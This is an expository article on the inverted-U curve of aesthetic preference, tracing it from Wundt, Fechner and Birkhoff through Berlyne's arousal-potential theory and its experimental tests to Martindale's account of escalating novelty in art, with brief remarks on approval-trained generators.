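# Novelty, arousal potential and the inverted-U curve of aesthetic preference

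## The question and the curve before Berlyne

The inverted U of aesthetic preference is a proposed relation between how much people like a thing and how novel or complex it is. The idea is that very plain or familiar things bore people and very strange or intricate ones put them off, so liking rises to a peak at moderate levels of novelty and complexity and then falls. Psychologists have argued over this since the nineteenth century. The shape of the curve also matters for predicting whether a system rewarded for what people like will settle on one kind of output, drift, or escalate. Such a system may be a painter who lives by sales or a computer program that engineers tune on users' votes. Its output can settle at the peak if the peak is fixed, but has no stopping point if liking only rises with novelty or complexity. If the peak shifts as people see more of the output, the output may follow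 it.

Hedonic value is how pleasant, liked or rewarding a stimulus is. Researchers measure it through people's ratings or choices, such as a score for a soup or a decision to order it again. Novelty is how much something differs from what a person has met before, so the taste of seaweed can be novel to one child and familiar to another. Complexity depends on how many parts a thing has, how much they vary and how irregularly they are arranged, so a Persian carpet is more complex than a doormat. Habituation is the weakening of a response as its stimulus repeats, as when a guest kept awake by a ticking clock on the first night no longer hears it by the fourth.

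The remaining terms belong to machine learning. A reward model is a program that learns from human judgments to predict how much people would approve of an output, and engineers use its prediction as the score in training. For example, after people have made many thousands of choices between two pictures of a dog on a beach, a program can learn to guess which picture they would choose from a pair nobody has judged. An approval-trained generator is a model that makes images, text or music and that its developers have tuned to raise human approval, or a reward model's prediction of it. A phone app that draws pictures would be one if its makers had adjusted it toward the drawings users preferred. Drift is a steady change in such a generator's output, in any direction, as approval training proceeds, such as beaches that get a little sunnier with every version. Escalation is drift toward ever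 higher arousal potential (a stimulus's total power to arouse whoever perceives it) with no resting point, such as sunsets that keep getting redder and busier. The psychologist Colin Martindale later claimed to find that pattern in the history of art.

### What Wundt plotted

The curve dates from 1874, when Wilhelm Wundt related the pleasantness of a sensation to its intensity in *Grundzüge der physiologischen Psychologie* ("Principles of Physiological Psychology"). He was not writing about art. In the preface, he said he was trying to mark off a new field of science, and he conceded that readers might doubt whether its time had come, since even some of the anatomy and physiology it relied on was uncertain.

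The horizontal axis of his curve is the strength of a sensation, starting at the threshold, the weakest stimulus a person can detect. Pleasantness lies above the axis and unpleasantness below it. Just past the threshold a sensation is faintly pleasant, and pleasantness rises with intensity to a peak. It then falls to zero, the point of indifference, and turns into displeasure that deepens as the stimulus gets stronger. For example, a few grains of sugar in tea make almost no difference, a spoonful is nice, and eight spoonfuls are cloying.

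Wundt's curve concerns the intensity of a stimulus, not its novelty or complexity. Making a drink sweeter does not make it more novel, and a simple taste has no parts to arrange. Wundt did hold that feelings move between opposites and that a single feeling which never changed would stop being a feeling. This is close to habituation, but his curve does not plot the effect of repetition. Reading it as a law of art means replacing intensity with novelty or complexity, and that substitution needs its own evidence.

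Even for taste, where the original claim fits most naturally, a century of later experiments gave it uneven support. Salty and sour solutions follow the curve, but bitter ones mostly become less pleasant as they get stronger. Liking for sweetness rises to a maximum and then, for most people, falls very little, while a minority of adults dislike sugar altogether. In ordinary drinking tests, animals' preference for sugar peaks at an intermediate concentration, but when experimenters eliminated the effects of sugar after swallowing, preference kept rising with concentration. The downturn therefore came from what happened after the taste. A peak in the data can come from some limit outside the liking under study, and it may vanish once that limit is removed.

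### Liking as a quantity

Wundt's curve assumes that one can measure pleasantness. Gustav Fechner, who had founded psychophysics (the study of how sensation depends on its physical stimulus), tried to measure it for art and form. In his first attempt, at an 1871 exhibition of two versions of a Holbein Madonna at the Dresden Museum, he asked visitors to write down their impressions, but few took part and many of those could not follow the instructions. In *Vorschule der Aesthetik* (1876) he argued for an aesthetics "from below", which starts from individual responses and works up to general laws. *Complexity and Aesthetic Preference for Diverse Visual Stimuli* (Nadal Roberts, 2007) describes Fechner's three methods, which are all still in use. People choose among objects, or they produce one to their own taste, or the researcher looks for the most common features of things a society already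 makes. In his famous experiment, Fechner used the method of choice. He laid ten white rectangles of equal area on a black table, ranging from a square to a shape two and a half times as long as wide, and asked people which they liked best. The favourite had sides in the ratio 34 to 21, close to the golden ratio.

Writers have made far too much of the preference for the golden rectangle. *The rise of golden numberism* (2026) points out that Fechner concluded only that a range of rectangles, including the golden one, pleased people most. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Aesthetics* adds that he found blue-collar workers liked the square equally well, and that he worried people might have been judging the rectangles by their resemblance to envelopes and books. Later research has not supported a preference for the golden ratio. Researchers did keep Fechner's procedure of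 showing many people objects that differ in one respect and counting their preferences.

Fechner also came closer than Wundt to the later theory of art, through two principles rather than his work on rectangles. His principle of the aesthetic centre, as Nadal Roberts summarises it, holds that people tolerate moderate activation more often and for longer than very high or very low activation, because it leaves them neither overstimulated nor understimulated. His principle of unitary connection holds that a pleasing thing balances complexity and order, a balance he described only in words.

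The American mathematician George David Birkhoff turned it into a formula in his book *Aesthetic Measure* (1933):

M = O / C

Here M is the aesthetic measure of an object, O its order and C its complexity. *Birkhoff's Aesthetic Measure* (Douchová, 2015) lays out the reasoning in detail. Roughly, perceiving an object takes effort, which grows with its complexity, and a feeling of value rewards that effort. The reward comes from symmetry, repetition, balance and the like, and M is the amount of reward per unit of effort. Because vases and poems might need different definitions of order, Birkhoff set out to define O and C "within each class of aesthetic objects" so that their ratio gives the measure of any object in the class. The quoted wording is from his book, as cited in a review, *Aesthetic Measure* (1934).

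For polygons the definitions are concrete enough to calculate with. Complexity is the number of straight lines on which all the sides lie. A six-pointed star has twelve sides, but they fall on six lines, so C is 6. Order is a sum of four terms minus a deduction. A figure earns 1 for symmetry about a vertical axis and 1 for looking balanced. For rotational symmetry a regular figure earns half the number of positions in which it coincides with itself during a full turn, up to a maximum of 3. It earns up to 2 for fitting a grid of horizontal and vertical lines. The deduction, also up to 2, covers unpleasing features such as very sharp angles or sides that nearly touch. Here are a square resting on its side and a regular six-pointed star standing on a point:

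| | Square | Six-pointed star |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical symmetry | 1 | 1 |
| Balance | 1 | 1 |
| Rotational symmetry | 2 | 3 |
| Fit to a grid | 2 | 1 |
| Deduction | 0 | 0 |
| Order, O | 6 | 6 |
| Complexity, C | 4 | 6 |
| Measure, M = O/C | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The two figures have the same order, so the star's measure is lower only because the star is more complex. For any fixed positive O, raising C lowers M, so M never peaks at a middle value of C. Birkhoff's formula therefore contradicts an inverted U, under which adding some complexity to a very plain figure should make it more likeable.

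Differences in order can make M seem to rise and then fall with complexity. An equilateral triangle has C = 3 and M = 7/6, or about 1.17, so the triangle, square and star, ranked from least to most complex, score 1.17, 1.5 and 1. The score rises from triangle to square because the triangle's order is only 3.5 and the square's is much higher. Greater complexity by itself would have lowered the score. Any experiment that varies complexity and lets order vary with it can mislead in the same way.

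No polygon can score more than 7 for order, so M cannot exceed 7/C, which is at most 1.4 for any figure whose sides lie on five or more lines. Triangles reach 7/6 at best, and among four-sided figures the ordinary rectangle comes second to the square, with 1.25. The level square, at 1.5, therefore scores higher than every other polygon. Birkhoff drew this conclusion himself and remarked that such mathematics becomes "a mere game if carried too far". The formula predicted people's preferences poorly. Of the tests Nadal Roberts collects, a couple supported it and more did not, and the correlations were usually positive but low. In the broadest test, from 1970, Hans Eysenck and a colleague asked more than 1,100 people to rate polygons. The ratings' correlation with M was 0.28 among art students and 0.04 among people without art education, so M accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation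 in the first group and practically none in the second.

Douchová takes a defence of Birkhoff from a 1968 review of the research. Birkhoff wanted M to measure a property of the object and deliberately left out the viewer's associations, while the psychologists measured viewers' preferences. The defence is fair, but if M makes no prediction about liking, it neither supports nor contradicts an inverted U.

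Eysenck also thought the formula was wrong. In 1941 he had seven men and seven women rank 64 of Birkhoff's polygons, and he found that they tended to prefer polygons with features related to complexity. He proposed multiplying order by complexity, M = O × C, where Birkhoff had divided. With Birkhoff's own values, the star then scores 36 and the square 24. A later study with 160 industrial apprentices also favoured the product over the ratio. The first sample was tiny, the apprentices were all men, and both studies used polygons from a single book. Still, by 1942 there were two explicit formulas for liking, one falling with complexity and one rising with it, and neither had a peak.

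### An optimal level of stimulation

The idea of a peak returned in the 1950s through research on motivation. Many psychologists then explained behaviour by drives such as hunger, pain and sex, and assumed that an animal without them would be more or less inactive. This view did not explain curiosity well. In *Drives and the C.N.S. (Conceptual Nervous System)*, Hebb (1955) collected cases that were hard to explain by such drives, including rats that very often took a long, variable route to food when a short, direct one was available.

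The most vivid case was an isolation experiment at his own university, McGill. Students received $20 a day, more than they could earn elsewhere, to see nothing, do nothing and hear or touch very little around the clock. They were content for perhaps four to eight hours, then wanted almost any kind of stimulation. Some had access to a recorded talk on the dangers of alcohol, meant for six-year-olds, and a student might ask for it 15 to 20 times in 30 hours. Others repeatedly asked for an old stock-market report. One man who needed the money quit anyway and took a hard-labour job for $7 or $8 a day.

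Hebb explained such findings by a system in the brain stem that physiologists had recently described. Signals from the senses reach the cortex, the brain's outer layer, by two routes. The direct route carries information and guides behaviour. The other is slow and diffuse, and its scrambled signals only tone up the cortex as a whole, an effect called arousal. When arousal is low, a small increase strengthens whatever the cortex is doing, so the animal tends to repeat an action that brought more stimulation. When arousal is already high, an increase interferes with finely adjusted activity, and the action breaks off. The same kind of stimulation can therefore attract when mild and repel when strong. Hebb applied this to bridge, golf, murder stories and mild danger, where threat and puzzle attract people up to a point and then repel them.

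Hebb's curve resembles Wundt's, but the axes differ. The horizontal axis is the state of the perceiver's brain, which depends only partly on the strength of the stimulus. The vertical axis is how effectively the senses guide behaviour. Hebb inferred attraction and repulsion from this and did not measure pleasure. His evidence came mainly from the two ends of the curve, bored students and people in fires and floods, of whom only 12 to 25 per cent responded intelligently, and nobody had traced the middle. Hebb admitted that not every mild threat or puzzle is rewarding and that the rules still had to be worked out.

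Other researchers arrived at the idea of an optimum by studying novelty. An animal that meets an unfamiliar object may approach it or retreat, and Sheldon (1969) noted that laboratory studies mostly reported approach while many field studies reported avoidance. Several authors had reconciled these findings by supposing that each organism has a preferred level of novel stimulation, which they variously described as a level of incongruity, complexity, or information per unit of time. This explanation can fit any result, because approach can be attributed to novelty below the optimum and avoidance to novelty above it. Testing it requires an independent measure of novelty and a range wide enough to show both sides of the peak.

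In 1957 the American psychologists Dember and Earl proposed a version of the curve in which the optimum keeps moving. In their account, each person has a preferred level of complexity but attends most to things slightly above it, and spending time with those things raises the preferred level.

Daniel Berlyne, whose early work on curiosity Hebb cited, adopted the optimum in its fixed form and applied it to aesthetics. He put arousal potential on the horizontal axis and counted novelty and complexity among the collative variables, the properties that depend on comparing a stimulus with others or with what one expected.

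## Berlyne's theory of arousal potential, 1960 to 1976

Daniel Berlyne studied curiosity before he turned to aesthetics in the late 1960s. He wrote his doctoral thesis on curiosity at Yale, and he taught at the University of Toronto from 1962 until his death in 1976. He wanted to know why people and animals explore their surroundings and seek out information, and why some people like looking at paintings or listening to music. In *Conflict, Arousal and Curiosity* (1960) he combined the behaviourist psychology of his day with brain physiology and the young field of information theory. He set out his theory of art in *Aesthetics and Psychobiology* (1971).

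Berlyne kept the shape of Wundt's curve but replaced intensity on the horizontal axis with arousal potential, a total to which intensity was only one contributor. A quiet piano piece can have high arousal potential if its harmonies are strange, and a loud pop song can have little for someone who hears it every morning. This change made the curve applicable to art but made the horizontal axis much harder to measure, because no instrument registers a song's total arousal potential for a particular listener the way a meter registers its loudness.

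### Where arousal potential comes from

Berlyne named three kinds of variable that give a stimulus its arousal potential. Psychophysical variables are physical properties such as brightness, loudness and colour saturation. Ecological variables are associations with things that matter biologically, such as food or danger, including learned signals such as a siren that someone connects with air raids. Collative variables include novelty, complexity, surprise and incongruity.

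The word "collative" comes from "collate", in the sense of comparing. To tell how surprising the last note of a tune is, for example, a listener has to compare it with the note they expected. Complexity fits the definition less obviously, but a viewer still has to compare the parts of a pattern with each other. All three kinds of variable can occur in one picture. In a painting of a house on fire at the bottom of the sea, the bright orange is psychophysical, the danger of fire is ecological, and the incongruity of flames under water is collative.

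As Nadal Roberts explains, Berlyne thought that these variables work mainly through the amount of information they convey. In information theory, an event carries more information the harder it is to predict. A grid whose squares are black or white at random carries one bit per square, since each square is like a coin toss. A chessboard has 64 squares but carries very little information, because anyone who has seen the first few can predict the rest. Experimenters could therefore put a number on a pattern's complexity without asking anyone's opinion, although the number need not match how complex the pattern looks.

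### Reward, aversion and the difference between them

Berlyne explained the curve by the activity of separate systems in the brain. A primary reward system responds to even a small rise in arousal and makes it pleasant, but its activity soon levels off. An aversion system makes arousal unpleasant. It becomes active only at higher levels of arousal, but its maximum activity is greater. Hedonic value is the reward system's activity minus the aversion system's.

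A person who has been sitting in a bare waiting room starts to look through a book of pictures that get steadily stranger. The first few are a welcome change because only the reward system responds to them. Further on, the aversion system also begins to respond, so each increase in strangeness adds less pleasure than the last and soon starts to reduce it. Near the end of the book, the reward system has reached its maximum response while the aversion system's response is still growing, and the person closes the book.

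Berlyne presented this as a pair of curves. A later formalization writes each of them as a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that starts near zero and levels off at a maximum:

H(x) = R / (1 + exp(−k(x − r))) − A / (1 + exp(−k(x − a)))

Here x is arousal potential, H is hedonic value, and R and A are the maximum activity of the reward and aversion systems. The parameters r and a are the levels of x at which each system reaches half its maximum, so they stand in for the thresholds, and k sets how steeply both curves climb. The following table uses illustrative values that do not come from an experiment: R = 1, A = 1.5, k = 1, r = 3 and a = 7.

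| Arousal potential, x | Reward | Aversion | Hedonic value, H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| 4.7 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 7.7 | 0.99 | 1.00 | about 0 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 1.32 | −0.32 |

Hedonic value peaks at about 0.71 near x = 4.7 and crosses zero near 7.7. The curve needs both assumptions about the aversion system. If the two systems had the same threshold, so that a equalled r, aversion would outweigh reward from the start and H would never be positive. If they had the same maximum, H would still rise and fall but would never drop below zero, so very strange art would leave people indifferent rather than repel them.

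Berlyne also proposed a secondary reward system, which the equation leaves out. It inhibits the aversion system, so a fall in arousal can be pleasant when arousal has been uncomfortably high, as when a baffling picture suddenly makes sense. People do seem to enjoy such moments, so the addition is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. If both a moderate rise in arousal and a fall from a high level can please, two people at the same level of arousal may like the same picture to different degrees, depending on their levels a moment earlier. An experimenter who collects a rating after ten seconds cannot easily tell how much of the liking comes from relief.

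### Three predictions

The theory's best-known prediction is that liking follows an inverted U when plotted against arousal potential, or against one of its sources with the others held constant. The observed shape depends heavily on the range of the stimuli. With the values in the table, liking would rise throughout if all the patterns lay between 1 and 4.5 and fall if they all lay above 5, and both results would be consistent with the theory.

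The theory also predicts that the sources of arousal potential add up, so more of one lowers the preferred level of another. Suppose the preferred total is 4.7. If a tune's novelty contributes 2, the best complexity contributes 2.7. If the tune comes from an unfamiliar tradition and its novelty contributes 3.2, the best complexity contributes only 1.5. People should therefore prefer simpler tunes in a foreign style than in their own. This is a more demanding test than the inverted U, because a trade-off between novelty and complexity is hard to explain unless both contribute to a single total, whereas a peak for complexity alone could arise for many reasons.

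The theory also implies that arousal from the surroundings counts toward the total. In a quiet room, a picture at the peak, x = 4.7, has a hedonic value of 0.71, and a plainer one at x = 3 has a value of 0.47. If a noisy room adds 1 to each x, the first picture's value drops to 0.62 and the second's rises to 0.66, so people should now prefer the plainer picture.

Martindale, who later tested the theory in seven experiments, thought it also implied that collative properties are the strongest predictors of preference. Experiments since 1988 have gone against all three predictions above. Evidence from the 1960s and 1970s was more favorable to the inverted U, though less so than many summaries suggest.

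### Looking for the peak

In 1964 the psychologists Munsinger and Kessen used random shapes to test for a peak in liking. They drilled ten thousand holes in a board one metre square and joined randomly chosen holes into polygons with 3 to 40 turns, or corners. They asked 92 men and 44 women how much they liked shapes at twelve levels of complexity. Liking rose from shapes with 5 turns to a maximum at about 10 and fell again by about 20, as the theory predicts.

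Outside that range the results did not fit. People liked shapes with 3 or 4 turns better than shapes with 5, and beyond 20 turns liking started to rise again. Munsinger and Kessen suspected that people liked the simplest shapes because they could easily classify them as triangles and quadrilaterals. To test this, they had 20 people rate regular and random versions of shapes with 3, 4 and 5 turns. Regularity made no significant difference for shapes with 3 or 4 turns but a very large one for those with 5, which suggested that people accept any three-sided figure as a triangle but do not accept an irregular pentagon as readily. For the most complex shapes, Munsinger and Kessen asked 48 men how many things each shape reminded them of. Shapes with 25 turns or more reminded them of far more things than shapes with a middling number of turns did, and Munsinger and Kessen concluded that this meaning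 made the most complex shapes seem less complex.

The explanation works for the complex shapes, because anything that makes a shape beyond the peak seem simpler moves it back toward the peak and should make people like it more. It does not work for the triangles, which already lie on the simple side of the peak. If being easy to classify makes a triangle seem simpler still, people should like it less. People liked triangles anyway, which suggests that they enjoy recognising a shape at once, whatever its complexity. Berlyne's mechanism does not account for this.

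Symmetry also changed the pattern. When Munsinger and Kessen reflected their random shapes about a vertical axis, liking rose steadily with the number of turns and had no peak. Eisenman and Gillens found something similar in 1968, when people shown twelve figures, each simple or complex and symmetrical or asymmetrical, strongly preferred the complex symmetrical ones. The experimenters said that symmetry lowers complexity because half of a symmetrical figure can be predicted from the other half. If so, the number of turns no longer measures complexity, and the predicted peak in liking depends on a quantity that nobody had measured separately.

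Vitz (1966) reported two studies of angular patterns in *Preference for different amounts of visual complexity*. He proposed his own mechanism, supposing that people find it rewarding to organise what they see and so prefer patterns near the limit of what they can take in. In one study 56 people judged eight patterns, and in the other 48 people judged six. Both groups ranked the whole set and chose between pairs. Average preference rose to a moderate level of complexity and then fell, but only about 60 per cent of individual participants showed this rise and fall. Vitz thought the others were responding to meanings they saw in the patterns.

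Nicki (1972) measured complexity in bits. He used grids of 2 by 2, 6 by 6 and 30 by 30 squares, with about half the squares filled in black at random. These grids carry 4, 36 and 900 bits. Each of 120 women students could press either of two switches, which showed grids of different complexity. The students chose medium grids over both simple and complex ones, and those offered only simple and complex grids showed no clear preference. These results fit an inverted U well, though they cover only three levels of complexity.

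Nicki also tested whether arousal from the surroundings counts toward the total. Half of the women heard white noise through earphones while they chose. The noise should have pushed them toward simpler grids, but it had no appreciable effect. Nicki suspected that the design and his measure of arousal, skin conductance, were at fault, so he recorded the brain waves of 60 other people as they looked at the grids. Brain waves lose their regular rhythm as a person becomes more aroused. By Berlyne's account, this loss should have grown with every step in complexity, but it was greatest for the medium grids.

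That result is a problem for the theory, even though the preferences fitted it. If medium grids are both the most arousing and the most popular, liking may simply rise with arousal, with no need for an aversion system to reduce it. The comparison is indirect, since the choices and the brain waves came from different people. A grid of 900 tiny random squares may also look like plain grey gravel, and so be boring despite its 900 bits. In that case, the number of bits did not measure how complex the grid looked to the viewer. Either way, an inverted U in people's choices does not show that Berlyne was right about its cause.

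Other experiments found no peak. In 1970 Osborne and Farley asked 30 students, half of them studying art, to judge 15 abstract paintings at three levels of complexity. The students gave the most complex paintings the highest scores, although scores rose most between the simple and medium paintings. All the paintings were famous, so familiarity may have affected the result. Kreitler, Zigler and Kreitler showed 84 children aged six to eight the figures that Berlyne had used, which vary in five kinds of complexity. In 1974 they reported no clear relation between any of the five and the children's preferences.

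### Interest against pleasure

People may want to look at something without finding it pleasant, as drivers do when they slow down to stare at a crash. Berlyne had separated the two responses by 1963. He showed people pairs of patterns in which one was more complex, for example because it had more elements or a less regular arrangement. Different groups saw the pairs for half a second, one second, three seconds or four, and then chose which pattern to see again. Those who had seen them for half a second or one second strongly favored the complex pattern. This tendency was weaker after three or four seconds and, by some accounts, reversed. In a second experiment, other people rated the complex patterns more interesting and the simple ones more pleasing.

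Berlyne explained this by distinguishing two kinds of exploration. Specific exploration is the attempt to find out about a particular thing, and it occurs when a person has seen too little of it to make it out. Diversive exploration is the search for pleasant stimulation from any source. After half a second, people still wanted to know what the complex pattern was, but after four seconds they knew and could choose what they enjoyed. Berlyne classed most aesthetic behaviour as diversive.

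Two levels of complexity cannot reveal a peak, however. In 1968 Wohlwill, in *Amount of stimulus exploration and preference as differential functions of stimulus complexity*, measured both exploration and preference at seven levels. He used 14 photographs of places, from Antarctic ice to the centre of Madison, Wisconsin, and 14 modern paintings. Judges had rated how much colour, shape, texture and the direction of the lines varied within each picture and, for the places, the mixture of natural and man-made things. In the main experiment, 28 students could view each picture as many times as they liked, for half a second at a time. Afterwards they looked at it without a time limit and rated how much they liked it from 1 to 7.

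The number of glimpses rose with complexity. For the places it went from an average of about 5.1 at the plainest level to 7.6 at the most complex, and for the paintings from about 2.9 to 8.3. Liking followed a different course. These averages for each level come from the ratings that Wohlwill gives for the separate pictures:

| Level of complexity | Liking, places | Liking, paintings |
|---|---|---|
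| 1 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| 7 | 4.0 | 3.9 |

Wohlwill found a significant bend in the liking scores but only a straight rise in the number of glimpses. This difference between the two responses is better supported than the peak in liking, which depends heavily on a few pictures. For the places, the peak is at level 4 because one lake scene scored 6.0, while a bridge over the Potomac with the same complexity scored 3.9. For the paintings, liking rose up to level 6 and fell only at level 7, which contained a single work, Léger's *New York*. With so few pictures at each level, the appeal of one picture can be mistaken for an effect of complexity.

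The number of glimpses may partly measure how long people needed to see what was in the picture, since a busy street takes more half-second looks to make out than an ice shelf does. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats attention as a sign of approval. A picture website that ranked images by how long people looked at them would favour busier images than one that asked people how much they liked them.

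Day (1967) asked how far interest would rise with complexity. He had 245 students compare polygons with 4 to 40 sides, a third of them judging complexity, a third interest and a third pleasingness. Interest rose up to the polygon with 28 sides and then dropped slightly. Pleasingness varied irregularly, with a slight overall decline. When he extended the range to 160 sides, polygons kept looking more complex as the number of sides increased, but both interest and pleasingness peaked and fell. According to Wohlwill, the peaks came at about 20 sides for pleasingness and 28 for interest, while Nadal Roberts puts both at 28. Interest can evidently also fall when complexity is high enough, and Wohlwill conceded that his own pictures may not have been complex enough to show this.

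Aitken (1974) likewise found that pleasingness stops rising sooner than interest. His participants ranked polygons with 4 to 40 sides, and on average both scores rose and then levelled off. The group averages never fell, so they did not form an inverted U, although some individuals' scores did and a few people preferred the simplest shapes. In interviews afterwards, participants said they had also judged the polygons by what they resembled and by how sharp or compact they looked.

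The gap between interest and pleasure also depends on the viewer. Francès (1976) showed pairs of designs to 36 university students and 36 manual workers. Both groups found the complex designs more interesting. The students also preferred them, while the workers tended to prefer the simple ones. He found the same pattern with photographs. Averaging the two groups' preferences would have hidden this difference.

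### What repetition does

If novelty is part of arousal potential, showing people the same pattern again should reduce that potential, and the effect on liking should depend on where the pattern started. If repetition lowers x in the table above by 1, a complex pattern that starts at 6 drops to 5, and its hedonic value rises from 0.55 to 0.70. A simple pattern that starts at 3 drops to 2, and its hedonic value falls from 0.47 to 0.26. With enough further repetition, the complex pattern should also pass the peak and lose its appeal.

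Berlyne's 1970 experiments with visual patterns, published as *Novelty, complexity, and hedonic value*, agreed with this. Simple patterns became less pleasant with repetition and complex ones more pleasant, and Saegert and Jellison got the same result that year. But these studies only compared simple patterns with complex ones. They did not measure how much complexity each participant liked best, so they could not show whether a pattern's change in pleasantness depended on which side of that person's peak it was on.

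Heyduk (1975), in *Rated preference for musical compositions as it relates to complexity and exposure*, tried to do this with music. He composed four 30-second piano pieces with the same tempo and metre. The simplest had 2 different chords and no syncopation. The others had 4, 8 and 12 chords, with more unusual harmonies at each step. In the most complex piece, the two hands played different syncopations. He played the four pieces twice to 120 students, who rated how much they liked each one and how complex it sounded. Their complexity ratings matched the order he had intended.

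On average, the students liked the third of the four pieces best. Of the 120 students, 85 had ratings with a single peak, meaning that their liking fell steadily as the pieces became simpler or more complex than their favourite. About 43 would be expected by chance. These individual ratings are better evidence than a peak in the group average, which can hide differences between listeners. However, they do not show that most listeners had an inverted U, because a steady rise or fall also counts as a single peak.

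Heyduk then played one of the four pieces to each student 16 more times. He predicted that liking would rise, at least for a while, if the piece was more complex than the student preferred, and fall steadily if it was simpler. He excluded 20 students whose ratings did not change and 12 whose ratings had more than one peak. His predictions were correct for 55 of the remaining 88, which is only a little better than chance. The result was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which counts only deviations in the predicted direction.

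Robert Zajonc had argued that repetition makes people like things more, and that any decline in liking in such experiments is temporary fatigue from hearing something too often in a short time. Only 21 of Heyduk's student listeners showed the consistent rise in liking that Zajonc's view implies. Fatigue may well explain some of the declines, since 16 playings with short gaps take only about twelve minutes. It does not explain why steady declines were more common among listeners who preferred more complexity than the piece offered, because everyone heard the repetitions equally close together.

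Longer experience had mixed effects on preference for complexity. Wohlwill notes that people with relevant training preferred more complexity in Munsinger and Kessen's work, as did musically trained listeners in Vitz's study of tone sequences. In Vitz's study of visual patterns, art training made no such difference. In Wohlwill's own experiment, students who knew more about modern painters were no more inclined than the others to keep looking at the complex paintings.

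These findings leave open what changes with experience. In Heyduk's account, the listener's preferred level of complexity stays the same, and the piece seems simpler as the listener learns it. Dember and Earl had proposed that the preferred level itself rises. Either account could explain why someone comes to like a difficult piece after several hearings. Heyduk's more easily explains why liking for a simple piece steadily declines, because in Dember and Earl's account only things slightly above the preferred level raise it.

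## Martindale's theory of artistic change, 1973 to 1990

Heyduk's students heard one piano piece 18 times in a single session. Colin Martindale, a psychologist at the University of Maine, asked how the same loss of interest through repetition would affect an art form over several centuries. He published a laboratory simulation in 1973, then measured poems, paintings and tunes from the fourteenth century onwards, and collected the work in his 1990 book, *The Clockwork Muse*.

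In *Aesthetic Evolution*, Martindale (1986) begins by asking how composers got by small steps from a Bach fugue to John Cage's *4′33″*, a piece that consists entirely of silence, when the two seem to share only the label "music". Many historians attribute such changes to changes in society. He thought these explanations were often circular, since a historian who says that Gothic cathedrals express the soaring medieval spirit has usually learned about that spirit from the cathedrals. He proposed a pressure inside art itself and compared it to gravity. Wars and politics affect how a style develops, just as a stone's shape affects how it rolls down a mountain, but given enough time the stone always ends up at the bottom.

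### Why later works need more

Martindale borrowed the outline of his theory from Darwin. Evolution of any kind needs variants, a way of preserving some of them, and a standard of selection that stays the same long enough for its effects to build up. Artists produce the variants, and books, scores and museums preserve them. Pleasure seemed a more stable standard than moral approval, which would lead a puritan society to reject pornography and a licentious one to neglect morally improving tales. People have presumably always chosen the works they enjoy, much as the females of some bird species choose the males with the brightest feathers, and such choices can push art in the same direction for many generations.

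Martindale took two premises from Berlyne, the inverted U and the loss of arousal potential with repetition. In 1986 he still treated the inverted U as well supported, though his own later experiments gave evidence against it. *Tizenkilencedik és huszadik századi amerikai novellák tartalmának és stílusának történelmi evolúciója* (Martindale and Martindale, 1989), a Hungarian article on the history of the American short story, adds that similar works lose arousal potential too. A style that began at the peak therefore moves down the low-arousal side of the curve, and artists who want to keep their audience must give the next work more arousal potential.

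The values used earlier to illustrate Berlyne's curve, with its peak at 4.7, make this easier to follow. Suppose that by the time each new generation of artists arrives, familiarity has taken another 1 off the arousal potential of every work in the tradition:

| Generation | Lost to familiarity | Hedonic value of a work that started at 4.7 | Starting level a new work needs to reach the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
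| 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.41 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.21 | 7.7 |

The fourth audience gets exactly as much arousal from its favourite works as the first audience got from its own. But those works start at 7.7, and the first audience would have found them neither pleasant nor unpleasant. A theory with a fixed peak can therefore predict escalation, because works have to keep changing to produce the level of arousal that people like best.

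In principle, artists could supply the extra arousal potential in any form. Composers could write louder music and painters could paint bigger pictures, but both soon reach practical limits, and a poet has almost no way of making a printed poem more intense. Adding meaning is also difficult, because readers may not be moved by what moves the poet, and in a religious age when every painter already paints the crucifixion, nobody can find a weightier subject. Novelty, incongruity and the other collative variables can be increased much further, so Martindale expected artists to rely on them eventually.

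Martindale thought that even a weak need to avoid boring people could produce the only lasting trend in poetry, because all poets share that need. He did not think that artists care mainly about novelty. A poet may want to win a lover, praise God or pay the rent, but these aims differ from poet to poet and push poetry in no consistent direction.

Martindale explained why the trend is gradual with peak shift, a finding from experiments on trained animals. An animal that is rewarded for responding to a tone of 200 hertz, but not to one of 100, will afterwards respond most strongly to a tone of perhaps 220. In the same way, an audience that likes bright paintings and dislikes pale ones should prefer the next paintings to be slightly brighter. Peak shift could equally make paintings paler if the audience had started out preferring pale ones. Martindale's theory uses it to explain the size of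 the steps and relies on habituation to explain their direction.

Habituation is a more convincing explanation of why art has to change than of why it has to become more complex. If boredom spreads only to similar works, a plain style should refresh an audience that is tired of ornate ones. Martindale mentions that critics rediscovered the beauty of baroque art in the 1920s and of mannerist art in the 1950s, which suggests that old styles can recover their appeal after a period of neglect. One could reply that artists have already used up the plain possibilities, so whatever is still new tends to be stranger. This reply depends on audiences remembering the old works, so it fails for forgotten styles.

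### How boredom passes to people who were never bored

In 1888 Adolf Göller, who wrote about architecture, had already argued that styles change because people tire of forms. Critics, including Wundt, found a logical error in this idea. Habituation happens within one person's nervous system, so the next generation doesn't inherit it. If a reader in 1650 was tired of sonnets, his granddaughter could still find the same sonnets new.

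Martindale answered that audiences change gradually, not in separate generations. He asked readers to picture the audience for French poetry on 1 January 1650 and again on 2 January. A few members may have died and a few newcomers may have replaced them, but nearly everyone is the same person, one day more familiar with the poetry. The newcomers are too few to influence taste, so they have to catch up or go along with the majority. The same happens every day, so boredom passes down through the centuries even though nobody lives that long.

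Martindale's answer meets only part of the objection. Suppose that 2 per cent of the audience, chosen at random, drops out each year and new readers take their place. On any date, 98 per cent of readers were already there the year before, as he says. But only about half of the original readers remain after 35 years, and about 13 per cent after a century. The newcomers must also become bored, perhaps by reading quickly through the older poetry or by copying the tastes of people who had tired of it. Habituation explains only the first case. In the second, the young learn a social norm from the old, and a norm can change for reasons unrelated to boredom. Martindale did not test which of the two happens.

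### Two ways to make something new

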